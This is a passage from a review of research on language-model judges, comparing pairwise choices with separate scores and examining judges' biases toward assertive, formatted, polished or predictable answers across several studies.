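In many pairs, the compliant response scored higher but was not chosen, so choosing did more than break ties between equal scores. Noisier choices probably don't explain this, because noise would also have caused errors when neither response was assertive. In the value model, either assertiveness gained weight relative to following instructions, or it seemed more pronounced beside a plain response. The test cannot distinguish between the two.

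The effect can also move models up a leaderboard. When the researchers made the responses of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on choices between pairs of responses. A ranking based on scoring each response separately changed less.

### Answers that look good but disobey the instruction

A year earlier, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers could make judges less or more accurate, depending on the pair. Their 319 adversarial pairs each contained an answer that looked good but did not follow the instruction. One instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer described a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other listed applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection. The researchers also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers.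 The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, separate scores | Adversarial pairs, choices | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Jeong and colleagues propose that a second answer supplies useful context in ordinary pairs but draws attention to superficial qualities in adversarial ones. This resembles the two opposing predictions from research on joint evaluation. In an ordinary pair, the second answer can show what the first left out. In an adversarial pair, it may add little except a contrast in polish, because a judge can check an answer against its instruction without seeing another.

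Ties probably account for much of the advantage that choosing has over scoring on ordinary pairs. The judges scored those pairs in whole numbers, so they often gave two decent answers the same score. The researchers also tried 358 pairs from another test that allowed no ties, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 94% of these pairs when choosing and 90% when scoring. The gap was 4 points instead of 17, although the pairs were different.

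Ties do not explain the adversarial results, because the judges' scores there were also averages and could differ by small fractions. Extra noise in the choices might explain why GPT-4o-mini fell from 78% to 68%, since noise pulls accuracy toward 50%, but it would not push GPT-3.5 Turbo down to 36%. When choosing between two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favor the one that merely looked good. It may have had the same preference when scoring answers separately, with noise in the scores hiding it.

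The researchers also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose. If the explanations reflect what determined the choice, the judge usually detected the flaw but gave it too little weight.

The disadvantage of choosing was smaller for more accurate judges. It was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 points, or six pairs out of 319, for GPT-4o. It may have disappeared in current models, but nobody appears to have rerun this experiment, or the one with restyled losers, on the models developers use as judges today.

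### Analyzing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues designed PREPAIR, a remedy that combines the two methods. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then sees both answers with both analyses and picks a winner. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with the human labels from 36% to 54%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%, as high as when GPT-4o-mini scored each answer separately. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o's agreement barely changed, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 67% to 64%.

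The researchers also tested a version in which the judge analyzed the answers one by one with both in view. GPT-4o-mini reached only 69% on the adversarial pairs in this version. The nine-point difference seems to come from whether the judge could see the rival answer while it analyzed each one. Having to choose cannot explain the difference, because both versions ended in a choice. For GPT-4o, the two versions gave the same result.

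*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two factors in another way. A large Llama model scored responses from 0 to 9, seeing either one or two at a time. The researchers turned each set of scores into pairs and used them to train a smaller model. Across five benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 34.0 before training, 43.5 after training on scores for single responses, and 41.5 after training on scores for responses seen together. The researchers suggest that seeing two responses at once overloads the judge. They measured only how well the trained models performed, so it is unknown whether the paired scores also gave more credit to style.

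Another approach, described in *FairJudge* (2026), is to train the judge both to score responses individually and to choose between the same responses in pairs, with a reward when its scores and choices agree. A judge could still favor the same style in both tasks, so the training also includes pairs with superficial changes that the judge should ignore.

### What newer judges gain and lose by choosing

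Comparing two responses directly can break ties between their single scores, which is often useful. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between the two. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and 60% of the pairs tied, compared with 4% when it chose between them. A judge may therefore make only coarse distinctions on a fine scale, which matters for any experiment that tries to match responses on their single ratings.

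GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favored one. When it chose between the two responses, it agreed with the reference in 78.5% of these pairs, ranging from 66% where the reference gap was small to 94% where it was large. Most of the preferences hidden by tied scores were therefore real differences by the reference's standard. If style also influenced the reference labels, some of this agreement could reflect a shared bias.

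*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that judges choosing between two responses detected subtle, deliberate changes in the values a response emphasized, with win rates of 55% to 65%. But scores from 0 to 10 hardly tracked the strength of those changes.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues for having judges choose between responses rather than score them, because choices are more reliable. A single judge comparing 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 items reached a reliability of 0.93, while no number of items was enough with rubric scores. But a judge that always rewarded the same style would also rank systems very consistently, even if its rankings were inaccurate.

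Judges can also pick a winner between two answers they score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, repeating every judgment 50 times. The scores in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges regularly picked winners. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences.

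Alternatively, the scores may have hidden some real preferences, because they averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room to separate two good answers. For half the pairs, no more than about 5% of repeated choices went against the majority. If the judges had detected no difference, their choices should have varied far more, unless something irrelevant, such as order, influenced them. For other pairs, the choices were close to random.

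The recent study most similar to the experiments on restyled text used speech. Huo and colleagues had the same synthetic voice read sentences from Wikipedia and simplified versions of them. The originals were probably harder to follow. When five model judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions, they preferred the original 71% of the time on average, but when they scored each version separately, the original had no consistent advantage. Human listeners preferred the original 55% of the time, which could have been chance. Side-by-side comparison again brought out an apparent preference for the version that was harder to follow.

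Loudness may be closer to ease of processing, since louder speech is usually easier to hear. The same judges favored a clip played 6 decibels louder 58% of the time, and people did so 61% of the time. Results were less consistent when the judges scored clips separately, and only one judge scored the louder clips significantly higher.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) examines Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five language-model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to people at 53%. Asking a judge to reason before deciding reduced the bias in most cases but did not remove it. People see formatting as layout, but a language model receives it as extra characters in the text, so the judges may have learned to associate it with good answers without finding formatted text any easier to process.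 These figures come from choices between two versions, so they don't show whether the same preference would appear in separate scores.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Predictability is the closest measurable counterpart to ease in a language model. Researchers measure it with the log-probabilities they also use to study typicality bias. They often reverse the sign and call the result surprise, so predictable text has low surprise. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) point out in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*

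Judges also favor more predictable text when choosing between two answers, though not strongly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, showed judges two answers to a multiple-choice question, one in English and one in another language. The less predictable an answer was compared with the other, the less the judge tended to favor it, with a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4. Judges still preferred some languages when the gap in predictability was the same, so predictability did not fully explain that preference.

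Models that score responses one at a time can instead favor text that is more surprising to them. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), models scored the same content in 23 languages and gave higher scores to the languages that were more surprising to them. Within a single language, however, more surprising answers to chat prompts mostly received lower scores. The researchers summed surprise over the whole response, so length may explain some of this second pattern.

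The average scores that prompted judges gave the same content varied by up to half a point on a five-point scale, depending on the language. But when two responses were in the same language, judges and reward models usually ranked the better one first, because the language shifts both scores equally and the shift cancels out. Comparing responses directly can therefore protect against some biases that distort separate scores.

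Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant also strengthens its preference for predictable text. Models trained on labels with a typicality bias might learn to reward typical writing as well as produce it. The researchers tested two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

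The writing became more predictable. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured with a base model from the other family.

To measure the judges' preferences, the researchers estimated

*p* = *a* + *b*(difference in surprise) + *c*(difference in log length),

where *p* is the probability that the judge picks a given story as better. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers predictable stories. For OLMo-2, *b* was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 after all the training. For Zephyr, it went from 0.024 to 0.076, away from predictable stories. Most of these estimates were compatible with no preference at all.

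With only ten writing prompts, the study could have missed a small change. The researchers therefore calculated one-sided 95% upper bounds on how far training could have moved a judge toward the more predictable story. The largest bound was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The researchers chose this calculation after seeing the results and note that the bounds may be too low because there were so few prompts.

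The bounds apply only to how much the preference grew during training. OLMo-2's base model already favored the more predictable story in an average pair by about 2.6 points, so training could have roughly doubled that preference without the study detecting it. The judges never scored a story alone, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing two stories together strengthens a preference for predictable writing.

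Each pair also combined stories from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories was hard to separate from a preference for the writing of less or more trained models. The researchers tried to fix this by having one Zephyr model write stories meant to differ only in predictability. Raising the randomness of its sampling made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" appears on a map. When the researchers compared eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they judged the more predictable story better in six, so a judge that prefers predictable stories might be responding to their quality.
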